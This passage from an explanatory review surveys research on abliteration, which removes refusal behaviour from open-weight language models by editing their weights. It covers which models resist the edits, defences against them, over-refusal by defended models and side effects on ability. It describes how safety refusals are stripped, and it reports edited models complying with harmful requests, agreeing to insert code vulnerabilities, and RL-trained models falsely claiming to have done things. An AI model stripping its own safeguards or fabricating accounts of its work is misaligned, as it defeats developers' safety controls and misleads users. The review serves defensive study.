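| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | 21.5% → 58.3% | 13.3% → 10.8% |
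| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | 14.5% → 13.2% | 4.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | 24.8% → 42.1% | 4.7% → 18.9% |

After direction-based edits, the newer release kept anywhere from 1 percentage point less refusal than its predecessor to 37 points more. After arbitrary-rank ablation, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. Young predicted that the newer release would keep more refusal after every edit. None of the four larger pairs fitted that prediction, and the small Qwen pair fitted it only in the first of two runs.

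### Where the edits failed

The clearest resistance to abliteration is in the OLMo family. Before editing, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 refused almost the same share of prompts. After the adjusted-direction edit, OLMo 2 refused 3.6% and Olmo 3.1 refused 65.0%. Olmo 3.1 refused 599 prompts that OLMo 2 did not, and the reverse was true of two.

None of the 100 versions of the edit tried on Olmo 3.1 exceeded the limit on KL divergence, so that limit can't explain this gap. The gap also depends on the kind of edit, since arbitrary-rank ablation left about as much refusal in Olmo 3.1 as in the older release.

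The mean-difference edit failed on Gemma 4. The edited model refused 90.1% of the harmful prompts, slightly more than the original. It was also the only one of the 42 edited models whose refusals of harmless prompts did not fall significantly. Raising the limit on KL divergence thirtyfold, to 3, would not have helped. Of the 100 versions, 28 had a divergence below 3, and all of them still refused at least 98 of the 100 development prompts. Refusals fell only in versions that differed even more from the original model.

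Yet arbitrary-rank ablation left Gemma 4 with a refusal rate of 0.6%, the lowest of any edited model in the main comparison. With only the mean-difference edit, Gemma 4's refusals would have seemed almost impossible to remove.

The cause of the failure is unknown. Other researchers have attributed a similar failure in Gemma 3 to a few very large values in the residual stream, which dominate the averages used to calculate the refusal direction. Young found that both Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 strongly amplify certain entries when they normalise a layer's output, which could make such values larger. But this amplification was more common in Gemma 2, where the same edit lowered refusals from 88.3% to 73.8%. Young did not measure the activations.

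Arbitrary-rank ablation may have succeeded on Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1 because it can change each matrix along 50 directions, while the direction-based edits change it along at most six. But the two kinds of edit also choose their changes in different ways, which could account for the results instead. The experiment therefore can't show that newer models spread refusal over more directions.

### Other explanations for the differences

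Some newer models refused more than their older counterparts even before abliteration, by 13.1 points for the larger Qwen pair, 16.4 for the smaller pair and 17.9 for Mistral Small. A higher refusal rate afterwards may therefore reflect a higher starting point.

To allow for this, Young took only the prompts that each original model had refused and calculated the share that its edited versions still refused. After direction-based edits, this share was 43.4 percentage points higher in Olmo 3.1 than in OLMo 2. It was 13.5 points higher in the newer small Qwen model, a difference that variation between runs could produce. In the other three pairs, the difference was less than 7 points in either direction. The newer Mistral Small refused far more requests than its predecessor before editing but about the same number afterwards, so stricter models are not always harder to edit.

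The choice of prompts can even reverse a result. Direction-based edits left 4.7 points more refusal in Gemma 4 than in Gemma 2. On the 200 malicious-code requests that Young had compiled, the difference was 49.3 points. On the 772 prompts from public test sets, it was −6.8 points. Together they give

(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 = 4.7

With only public prompts, the newer Gemma would have appeared easier to edit. OLMo's increase was much larger on the public prompts (45.2 points) than on the code requests (4.8 points). Many edited models refused none of the code requests, which left little room for a difference on them.

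Architecture also affects how much refusal remains, because the output normalisation in both Gemma and both OLMo models can restore part of a removed direction. When Young corrected the adjusted-direction edit for this, refusal fell by 19.9 points in Gemma 4 but only 4.2 in Gemma 2. Some of Gemma 4's apparent resistance to that edit therefore came from its normalisation, though the corrected model also became much worse at writing code, so damage may have contributed to the fall. The correction lowered refusal by only 3.1 points in the older OLMo model and 7.5 in the newer one, leaving a gap of 57.0 points between them.

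The releases also differ in ways other than their safety training, and Young could not separate the effects of those differences from the effects of the training. For example, Qwen3.8 replaces ordinary attention in some layers with a different mechanism, and most of Olmo 3.1's attention layers attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens.

The limit on KL divergence had a large effect on arbitrary-rank ablation. The table shows how many of the 100 development prompts the best version still refused under each of three limits, according to the phrase search.

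| Limit on KL divergence | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3.8-27B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 98 | 86 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 63 | 53 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 21 | 13 |

Qwen3.8 looks almost immune to abliteration under the strictest limit but only moderately resistant under the loosest. No limit is obviously the right one, so there is no single answer to how much refusal remains in this model.

Young ran the search only once for each edit of the larger models, and a single run can be misleading. In the small Qwen pair, the newer model refused 14.2 points more than the older one after the first run of arbitrary-rank ablation, but the difference disappeared in the second. Hardware may also matter. When Young rebuilt four of the chosen arbitrary-rank edits on a different kind of graphics card from the one used in the search, the edited models' refusal counts changed by 5 to 9 per 100 prompts.

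Five of the 16 differences between the larger models exceeded Young's 26-point noise threshold, which assumes that results vary equally at every refusal rate. It is also plausible that results vary less near 0% and 100%, in which case only the 61-point gap between the OLMo releases after the adjusted-direction edit stands out.

### Models that reason before answering

Young switched off the written reasoning that many recent models normally produce before they answer. Without it, a model must begin either a refusal or an answer with its first word, whereas the outcome in a reasoning model can depend on what it writes first.

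*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, revised 2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and two small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger R1. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning and then five answers from each. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT's method.

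Answers that followed the same reasoning varied much less than all 25 answers together, which indicates that the reasoning affected the answer. The average standard deviation fell from 0.212 to 0.108 in DeepSeek's Llama-based model, and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS, which almost always gave the same kind of answer once it had written its reasoning.

In the Llama-based model, the first sentence of the reasoning sometimes decided the outcome. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. In GPT-OSS, the outcome became clear more gradually as the reasoning went on.

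The researchers then calculated two refusal directions by comparing prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered. One direction came from activations at the end of the prompt and the other from activations during the reasoning. They removed each direction in turn and tested the models on 487 prompts they had not used to calculate the directions. The table gives the share of prompts refused.

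| Model | Unedited | Direction from end of prompt removed | Direction from reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

These figures probably understate the refusals that remain, because Yamaguchi and colleagues counted a prompt as refused only if its answers averaged below 0.4. If a model refused a prompt half the time and complied fully the other half, its answers would average 0.5 and the prompt would not count as refused.

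A harder test used 24 prompts that all four unedited models had always refused. After the removal, average scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the direction. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS scored between 0.50 and 0.60. Some of these low averages reflect broken output rather than refusal. When the researchers removed the end-of-prompt direction from GPT-OSS, 39.9% of its outputs never finished, in some cases because the reasoning looped or turned into gibberish, and each unfinished output scored 0. The overall average was 0.562, so the finished answers averaged about 0.94 (0.562 / 0.601), which means that they were rarely refusals.

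Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that removing a direction is less reliable in reasoning models than in other chat models and does more damage to their general abilities. The damage and the results on the 24 prompts support this, but the comparison with other chat models is indirect because they did not test similar models without reasoning on the same prompts. Their judge was also an unedited copy of GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models in the study, although its scores resembled GPT-4o-mini's on a sample of 200 answers.

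The directions from the prompt and from the reasoning generally had low cosine similarity, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal in these models. Removing either one still cut GPT-OSS's refusals from 93.4% to 7.0% or less. Written reasoning influences whether a model refuses, but in this study it did little to protect refusals from the edit.

### Whether newer models resist the edit

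Weidmann's claim holds for only some models. It fits OLMo well, possibly because of protective training, though Young did not test this. It doesn't fit Mistral Small, where direction-based edits worked about as well on both releases. Arbitrary-rank ablation is not a consistent exception, because it left 40.4% refusal in Qwen3.8. An earlier comparison of 24 open models, which Young cites, also found that the effect of abliteration depended on the particular model rather than its size.

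A high refusal rate after one edit is also weak evidence that the refusals are hard to remove. Young tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than Young's most effective edit of the same original. The refusal rates for Qwen3.8 were 1.4% for the published model and 14.0% for Young's, and for Olmo 3.1 they were 0.7% and 10.8%. The four published models' answers to harmless prompts had changed more from the originals', but their average scores on five capability tests stayed within one point of the originals'. Olmo 3.1 still refused 65.0% of harmful prompts after one edit, but another edit removed nearly all of its refusals.

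## Training refusals to survive the edit

After ordinary safety training, a model's refusals often depend on a direction that anyone with the weights can calculate and remove. Before releasing a model, a developer can train it to refuse without that direction, or make the direction harder to find. Either protection works only if the unprotected version stays private. As Truong (2026) points out in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, an attacker who has the original weights can edit those instead.

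### Removing the direction during training

The most direct approach is to remove the refusal direction while the model trains and teach it to refuse anyway. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) did this for some of the harmful requests in their training data. The model could not use the direction on those requests, so training had to tie refusal to other information. The direction shifts as the weights change, so they recalculated it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They also trained on ordinary conversations and on harmless prompts that look dangerous, to limit over-refusal.

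They then tested each model on 400 harmful requests, removing the direction as the model ran. The table shows the attack success rates, averaged over three judges.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The middle column is for models trained on the same refusals without the removal. On Llama, training on those extra refusals made almost no difference, so the removal accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On Gemma, training on the extra refusals accounts for about two thirds of it.

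In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the direction at random layers and tokens. They also trained the models to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. Attack success with the direction removed fell from 92.5% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 78.9% to zero on Gemma-7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% on Llama-2-7B.

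The strength of this training depends on a probability *p*. The software selects each layer with probability *p* and then each token within it with probability *p*, so it removes the direction at a particular layer and token with probability *p*². The next table shows the effect on Llama-3-8B. The over-refusal rates come from 200 harmless prompts.

| *p* | Chance of removal at each point | Attack success | Over-refusal |
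|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Most of the protection appears between *p* = 0.3 and 0.5, and higher values mainly add over-refusal. The 3.3% at *p* = 0.5 differs from the 0.2% in the main results for the same setting, so small differences here mean little.

The two studies got different results from recalculating the direction during training. When Xie and colleagues tried it on Llama-3-8B, attack success stayed at 75.8%, and they used one fixed direction instead. Yu and colleagues recalculated it and reduced attack success to 10.4% on the same model. The training procedures differ in several other ways, and neither study isolates the reason for the gap.

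*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a training method that simulates the weight edit. Each training step abliterates a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that the edited copy becomes less likely to produce harmful answers. Abliteration's success rate fell from 99% to 65% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 93% to 49% on Gemma-3-1B. The remaining rates are high partly because the test counts a request as answered if any of many versions of the edit (96 for Llama) produces a harmful answer, so a single edited model would answer fewer requests.

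### Longer refusals

Most refusals are short and use similar wording. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suggest that this concentrates refusal in a single direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal included a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. They fine-tuned three models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary answers, then abliterated both the original and the fine-tuned versions.

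| Model | Refusals, original model | Refusals, trained on longer refusals | MMLU, trained on longer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% | 59.6 → 54.4 |

Abliteration lowered refusal rates by less than 10 percentage points in the fine-tuned models and by nearly 80 in the originals. It also reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, by 37.8% in the original Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 13.4% in the fine-tuned version. This fits the idea that longer refusals leave more of the difference between harmful and harmless requests outside the direction that abliteration removes.

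The study has no comparison model trained on the same prompts with short refusals, so some of the benefit may come from the extra refusal training. The judge also labeled responses only as safe or unsafe, so a harmless but muddled response could count as a refusal. This matters most for Llama-2, where only 89.1% of responses were coherent after the edit.

### Decoy directions

A developer can also leave the refusal mechanism alone and interfere with the calculation used to find it. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) rewrite a few MLP neurons that normally contribute little. When a request produces a large component along the refusal direction, these neurons add a much larger decoy vector perpendicular to it. The difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, which the calculation uses to find the refusal direction, then consists mostly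 of the decoy.

Suppose the refusal part of that difference has length 1 and the decoy part has length 10. The total length is √(1² + 10²), or about 10.05, so the calculated direction has a cosine of about 0.10 with the refusal direction. But a low cosine doesn't guarantee that refusals survive, because if an activation contains the two parts in the same proportion, removing the calculated direction removes both.

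The tests are therefore better evidence than the geometry. On Llama-3-8B, removing the calculated direction at run time succeeded on 85.1% of harmful requests without the defence and 1.8% with it. Heretic's success rate fell from 88.7% to 18%, counting only the most successful of 200 versions of its edit. With random perpendicular decoys, run-time removal still succeeded on 72.3% of requests, so the protection came from optimising the decoys against a simulated attack. In five other model families, the optimised decoys kept run-time removal's success rate below 10%.

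Truong's refusal aliases, a related method, replace the refusal signal with small random vectors and adjust later matrices so that the model still responds to the signal. On Truong's own refusal score, where higher means more refusal, they raised abliterated Llama-3-8B from 5.7 to 7.8. Gemma-2-9B rose much further, from −16.0 to −1.3, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 56.2% to 33.6% even without an attack.

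### Making harmful and harmless requests harder to separate

The November 2026 defence INSEP tries to remove the difference that the calculation relies on. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, measure how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along the refusal direction:

*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / (*v*₁ + *v*₂)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average components for harmful and harmless requests, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are their variances. If the averages are 4 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, *d* is 9. Training that brings the averages to 2.6 and 2.4 reduces *d* to 0.04. Halving every activation would leave *d* at 9, so training can't lower *d* just by shrinking the activations.

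At each training step, the software selects the harmful and harmless requests that are easiest to tell apart and adjusts the weights to reduce *d* on them. This alone could destroy refusal, so the training also preserves the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests. Refusal then has to depend on something other than the calculated direction.

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models, from 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tested them against four kinds of weight edit and one attack that supplies the start of a compliant answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score (from 0 to 1) after ordinary abliteration was 0.801 without a defence and 0.052 with INSEP. After Heretic's edit, the scores were 0.847 and 0.171.

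They ranked the defences by an overall score:

(1 − average harm) × lowest behaviour score × share of MMLU accuracy kept

The behaviour scores are the share of coherent responses, the share that address the question, and one minus the over-refusal rate. For INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B, the result is 0.925 × 0.936 × 1, or about 0.87. Averaged over the eight models, INSEP scored 0.799, the next-best defence 0.563 and the undefended models 0.469.

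INSEP's developers designed this score and ran every other defence at its published settings, which may not suit all eight models. When they tuned four of those defences on Qwen2.5-7B, the best reached 0.763, still below the 0.776 that INSEP scores when only the most harmful attack is counted. A more important limitation is that the attacks mostly calculated the direction from prompts that overlapped INSEP's training data. INSEP's protection also held in a test with separate prompts, but the comparison with other defences mainly used the overlapping ones.

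### Safety in the pretraining data

The defences so far modify a finished chat model, whereas safety pretraining changes the text from which the model first learns language. Agnihotri and colleagues tested ten models, six of which are versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 pretrained on different text. They tested each model with and without the edit, for a total of 20 systems, and sent each system 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

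The first of the six versions uses unfiltered text, and the second uses only text that a classifier rated safe. The third adds unsafe passages that were rewritten to be educational or cautionary. The fourth and fifth each extend the third, one with tags that mark harmful content and the other with example refusals. The sixth combines all of these methods.

The sixth version kept the most refusals and changed least after the edit. Rewritten text with tags also lost few refusals, and adding example refusals to the rewritten text gave some protection. The third version, with rewritten text alone, refused more harmful prompts than any other version before the edit but answered many of them afterwards.

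Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that combining these kinds of data spreads the safety signal over more of the model's internal features, but they did not measure this. Their 50 harmful prompts are too few to reliably rank versions with similar results, because a refusal rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way. The edit may also have been weak, since it removed no refusals from a Qwen3 model, while Yamaguchi and colleagues' edit removed most of Qwen3-8B's. The full recipe might lose more refusals under a stronger edit, and nobody has shown that the result holds for larger models.

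### Protection against other attacks

The main objection is that a defence built against one attack may fail against another, as Young warns about defences that target the calculation of a direction. SEAM, for example, is meant to make a model deteriorate if someone fine-tunes it for harmful uses. When Kuo and colleagues abliterated a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with SEAM, the share of HarmBench's harmful requests it answered rose from 1% to 93%.

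Muhamed and colleagues found similar gaps among defences that resist removal of a direction. The table below shows their results for Llama-3-8B, leaving out two defences whose answers got worse after Heretic's edit. Latent adversarial training teaches the model to refuse even when its residual stream is disturbed, while circuit breakers and RepBend change how the model represents harmful content. The fourth column uses XSTest's harmless prompts.

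| Defence | Success of run-time removal | Success of Heretic | Harmless prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% | 68.1 |
| Training with the direction removed | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% | 67.2 |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8% | 82.3% | 20.8% | 67.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% | 67.6 |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% | 64.4 |
| Decoy directions | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% | 66.8 |

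One option for defenders is to combine defences. Kuo and colleagues' abliteration training alone did nothing against harmful fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, a defence against fine-tuning, it reduced the success rate of harmful fine-tuning from 76.6% to 43.0% and that of abliteration from 99% to 67%.

Brugere and colleagues argue that a defence should target what the attacks have in common, and INSEP's results across four kinds of edit support this. They claim only that INSEP makes attacks harder, not impossible.

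Muhamed and colleagues reply that most people who remove refusals use public, automated tools, so a defence against those tools is worth having if it needs little computation. Optimising their decoys takes about two minutes on one graphics card. When the attacker adapted to the defence, attack success reached 65% with decoys and 58% with the best trained alternative, so their method offers similar protection for much less computation. Neither they nor Brugere and colleagues tested harmful fine-tuning.

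These defences are hard to assess because testing has been narrow. According to Brugere and colleagues, earlier studies tested each abliteration defence against at most one attack of this kind. *Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes another defence that modifies the weights, but it covers only edit searches like Heretic's and does not compare the defence directly with earlier ones.

### Over-refusal and lost ability

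Some defences reduce harmful answers partly by making the model refuse more of everything. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B answered only about a fifth of the harmless prompts after latent adversarial training, and 60.4% after training with the direction removed. Yu and colleagues had reported 97.6% for their own version of the second method. The two studies used different judges and different numbers of prompts, and probably different copies of the trained model, so it is uncertain how much that method increases refusals of harmless prompts.

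Over-refusal can sometimes be corrected afterwards. Muhamed and colleagues calculated a second direction from harmless prompts that the protected model had refused, then removed that direction from the weights. The share of harmless prompts answered rose from 91.6% to 99.2%, while Heretic's success rate rose only from 18.0% to 22.3%. Kuo and colleagues, whose training increased Gemma-3-1B's refusals of ordinary instructions from zero to 11%, report no such correction.

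Loss of ability varies just as much. INSEP left Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy unchanged, while TAR reduced Llama-3.1-8B's from 68.0% to 47.4%. A damaged model can look safe simply because it no longer gives useful answers. When Brugere and colleagues applied refusal aliases to Qwen2.5-7B, harm scores were among the lowest of any defence, but only about 54% of the responses were coherent. On the smallest Llama model, latent adversarial training reduced average harm to 0.003, but the model also refused 86% of harmless prompts.

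## What else abliteration changes

Arditi and colleagues presented their weight edit as a way to disable refusal with minimal effect on a model's other abilities. Later tests support this for many models, but some became much worse at mathematics or programming after the edit. Edited models have also made different decisions from the originals on a task that the originals never refused.

### Scores on standard tests

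In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported scores for the largest model in each of five families before and after the edit. Scores changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The only consistent loss was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that each have a popular but false answer, where all five models' scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. These models are now old, but the same loss has appeared in newer ones.

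TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. Whatever makes a model cautious about these subjects may also help it reject common misconceptions. Earlier researchers saw a similar fall in TruthfulQA scores after fine-tuning models to stop refusing.

An informal test in 2026 found a larger loss in an abliterated version of Qwen3.5-27B with more than 200,000 downloads. It scored 0.7 points below the original on MMLU and 6.9 points below on TruthfulQA. The publisher had chosen the refusal direction by a rule of thumb, so crude editing might have caused the loss. To check, the tester edited the original using Arditi and colleagues' selection method, which rejects directions that disturb harmless answers. This barely reduced the loss. The new version scored 6.2 points below the original on TruthfulQA, compared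 with 7.0 for the downloaded version in the same session. It refused none of 39 harmful prompts, while the downloaded version refused seven.

These tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten answers, so they don't measure how often an edited model would state a falsehood in its own words.

Abliteration's effects on mathematics have ranged from negligible to severe. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared several tools on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For three of the models, it gives GSM8K scores for the original and for versions edited with each of three tools. Heretic searches for good settings, while the other two tools make a single pass.

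| Model | Original | Heretic | Single-pass tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6%, 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6%, 44.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4%, 70.5% |

Yi's loss of 18.8 points is far too large to be sampling error. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside the model. Even if they do, the loss isn't inevitable, since the single-pass edits left Yi's score almost unchanged. But the comparison reports remaining refusals only for Heretic, so the other edits may have done less damage because they removed fewer refusals.

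In Young's 2026 study of larger and newer models, the average score on five tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points across the 42 edited models. An average can hide a large loss on one test. For example, OLMo-2-32B's score on one of the two programming tests fell by 13.2 points after arbitrary-rank ablation.

### What KL divergence misses

Abliteration tools that limit KL divergence usually measure it only for the first token of the reply, on a set of harmless prompts:

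*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to token *i*. The divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at every position, averaged over the replies the original might write:

*D*(reply) = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ

A first-token measurement covers only *D*₁. Replies to harmless requests often begin predictably, so an edited model can start a mathematics answer normally and still make a mistake in the third line of working.

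Young found essentially no correlation (−0.03) between first-token divergence and the change in test scores across 56 edited models. The change in scores correlated more strongly (−0.48) with how much less probable the edited model made each token in the original model's own answers to 350 harmless prompts. Models with larger drops in probability tended to lose more ability, but the relationship was loose.

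Small differences add up over a long answer. If the log-probability falls by an average of 0.05 per token, the total over 300 tokens is 15, and the edited model is about 3.3 million (*e*¹⁵) times less likely to write exactly the same answer. Its new answer might be just as good, which is one reason even this measure can't replace testing the model's abilities.

Some of the worst losses occurred in models with low first-token divergence. When Young corrected one edit of Gemma 4 for the model's output normalisation, the edited model's divergence stayed within the study's limit of 0.1, but its score on a programming test fell by 53.0 points. In the 2025 comparison, Heretic's edit of DeepSeek-7B had the lowest divergence of the eight models measured, 0.043, but lost about 4.5 points in mathematics. Mistral-7B had a divergence of 0.317 and lost almost nothing.

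The measured change also depends on the prompts used. The more careful edit of Qwen3.5-27B had a divergence of only 0.034 on harmless requests, but it lost 6.2 points on TruthfulQA, whose questions are unlike those requests.

### Decisions and confidence

Most benchmarks measure whether a model's answers are right and reveal little about how it leans when the evidence is unclear. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) studied this by asking models to bet on whether share prices would rise or fall. Each model played a fund's research director and read the same analysts' briefs and debate about a company. It then made a prediction, stated its confidence and wrote a sentence arguing against its own decision.

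The experiment tested the original and abliterated versions of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B. Each of the four models made five predictions per company each week for 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. Over 18 weeks, that came to 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. The original models never refused, so abliteration had no refusals to remove.

| Effect of the edit | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
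| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Words such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |

Both edited models were more optimistic than their originals, whether the market rose or fell that week. This is the strongest result, because Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data. The word counts are more tentative, because Fafuła finalized the word list afterwards. Stated confidence moved in opposite directions in the two models, although the change in Gemma was tiny.

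The extra optimism did not improve the predictions, and none of the four models showed any skill at forecasting. The edited Gemma earned more than the original in rising weeks and less in falling ones, as would be expected from betting on rises more often.

Fafuła concludes that the edit disturbed a decision process unrelated to refusal. The refusal direction might instead carry some general caution, which can influence an answer without being strong enough to cause a refusal. Abliteration would then remove that caution from harmless tasks too. Qwen's higher confidence fits this explanation, but Gemma's slightly lower confidence does not. The experiment also didn't test removing an unrelated direction, so it can't show whether the optimism comes from losing the refusal direction or whether any edit of similar size would cause it.

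It is also unclear whether the result holds for other models, tasks or languages. Both edited models came from one publisher, whose exact method is not public, and the experiment used a single task in Polish. The models may have become more positive in general, or only in this role.

Two mistakes in Fafuła's work show how easily something other than the edit can make the models differ. In a pilot, Fafuła compared two models whose weights had been compressed with different software, and the edited one appeared to have stopped expressing doubt. With uncompressed models, the edited Gemma reported slightly less confidence than the original. Later, the chat template supplied with the edited Gemma garbled the system prompt, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original template. Someone who downloads an abliterated model may therefore notice changes that have nothing to do with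 removing refusals.

### Willingness and competence

An edited model that accepts more requests can seem more capable even if it does the work no better. Young cites a study in which removing one direction raised a model's score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50, while its rate of unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47. Young also cites a study in which abliterated coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

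In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on defensive security work, where a refusal can be an obstacle. They asked the original Gemma-4-31B and an abliterated version to repair 59 known vulnerabilities in Java programs. They worded each request in three ways: as an ordinary code review, as a review that the user said was authorised, and as a review described in security terminology. This gave 177 tasks per model.

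| Stage reached | Original | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 53 (29.9%) | 120 (67.8%) |
| Patch could be applied | 44 (24.9%) | 115 (65.0%) |
| Program compiled | 16 (9.0%) | 58 (32.8%) |
| Known attack blocked | 3 (1.7%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| All tests passed | 2 (1.1%) | 6 (3.4%) |

The edited model supplied 120 usable patches, compared with the original's 53, and a larger share of them compiled (48% against 30%). But only 6 of the edited model's usable patches (5.0%) passed every test, compared with 2 of the original's (3.8%). Chance could easily account for a difference that small.

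Much of the gap came from how the wording affected the original model, which produced 32 usable patches for the ordinary reviews, 13 for the authorised ones and 8 for those in security terminology. With ordinary wording, the original made two complete repairs and the edited model made one. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in other programming languages. Of 71 Python vulnerabilities, the original repaired 6 and the edited model 5. Of 65 in C and C++, the original repaired 7 and the edited model 4. These numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that abliteration made Gemma better at repairing code.

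Willingness to answer doesn't explain every result. When Li and colleagues asked the original and edited versions of Qwen3.6-27B which lines of a program were vulnerable, both gave usable answers at least 98% of the time. On a larger set of these questions, the edited model's first choice was right 7.0% of the time and the original's 4.1%. The original may hold back without refusing, but the two compressed files came from different publishers, so the edit may not be the only difference between them.

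*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) measured how many of the answers that complied with harmful requests were also valid. After abliteration, the share fell from 84.0% to 78.3% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 93.3% to 77.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. The original models complied with less than a quarter of the requests and the abliterated versions with more than two thirds. The additional requests may have been harder to answer well, so the drop doesn't prove that the models lost skill.

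### Abliteration and harmful training

Kabir and Tiganj also compared abliteration with two kinds of harmful training on the same two models. One was supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, and the other was reinforcement learning in which a judge model rewarded the harmful answers that the model wrote. All three methods brought both models close to the maximum harmfulness score, but their side effects were very different.

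The table gives each result for Qwen2.5-7B and then Llama-3.1-8B. Higher is better except in the last row, which shows how often a model made up an answer to a question about something that doesn't exist.

| Test | Original | Abliteration | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.8% / 76.9% | 84.7% / 77.0% | 83.7% / 77.5% | 74.6% / 2.4% |
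| Following instructions (IFEval) | 68.9% / 60.3% | 69.5% / 60.9% | 66.8% / 60.9% | 24.9% / 23.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 62.9% / 55.0% | 60.2% / 50.8% | 60.0% / 45.0% | 45.9% / 41.4% |
| Recognising hateful text (ToxiGen) | 83.4% / 84.9% | 68.4% / 83.0% | 82.9% / 76.0% | 58.7% / 43.2% |
| Made-up answers | 60.8% / 16.0% | 75.5% / 12.5% | 98.8% / 97.0% | 96.8% / 98.3% |

Abliteration left mathematical ability and instruction-following intact but again lowered TruthfulQA scores. Its other effects depended on the model. Qwen became much worse at recognising hateful text and made up more answers, while Llama changed little on either test.

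Reinforcement learning also preserved most abilities, but it taught the models to comply with almost any request, even by claiming to have done things they had no means of doing. Fifty more training steps that rewarded them for admitting their limits cut the rate of made-up answers to 2.0% for Llama and 78.8% for Qwen. Both models remained willing to answer harmful requests, so this willingness is at least partly separate from the tendency to make things up.

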